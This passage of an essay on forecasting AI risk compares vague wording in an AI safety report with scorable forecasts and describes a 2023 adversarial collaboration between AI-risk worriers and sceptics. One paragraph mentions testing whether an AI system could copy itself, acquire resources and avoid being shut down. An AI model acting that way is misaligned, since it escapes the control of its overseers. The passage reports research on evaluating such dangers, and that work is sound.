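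The safety report notes where experts disagree, but usually in words, without saying how many hold each view. The first edition, for instance, said that progress in the coming years might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. This described the disagreement honestly, but no result could have contradicted it, so readers can't score it as they can score LEAP.

Climate science offers some evidence that scientific assessments lean towards cautious wording. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to underpredict important changes because their professional norms favour restraint. An AI panel may also understate new abilities, since developers often announce them first and careful authors wait for independent tests. But caution about danger can have the opposite effect, leading authors to include a risk before the evidence for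 it is strong. For current capabilities, understatement is probably the larger effect, because panels have to rely on published research that is already out of date.

### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose a test together before anyone knows the result. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

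One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

The two groups agreed much more about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects on humanity within a thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would transform the world and how people would respond. Capability tests can't settle those questions. Adversarial collaboration should work better for narrower disputes, such as how much AI speeds up programming, where both sides could agree on the tasks and scoring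 and get an answer within months.
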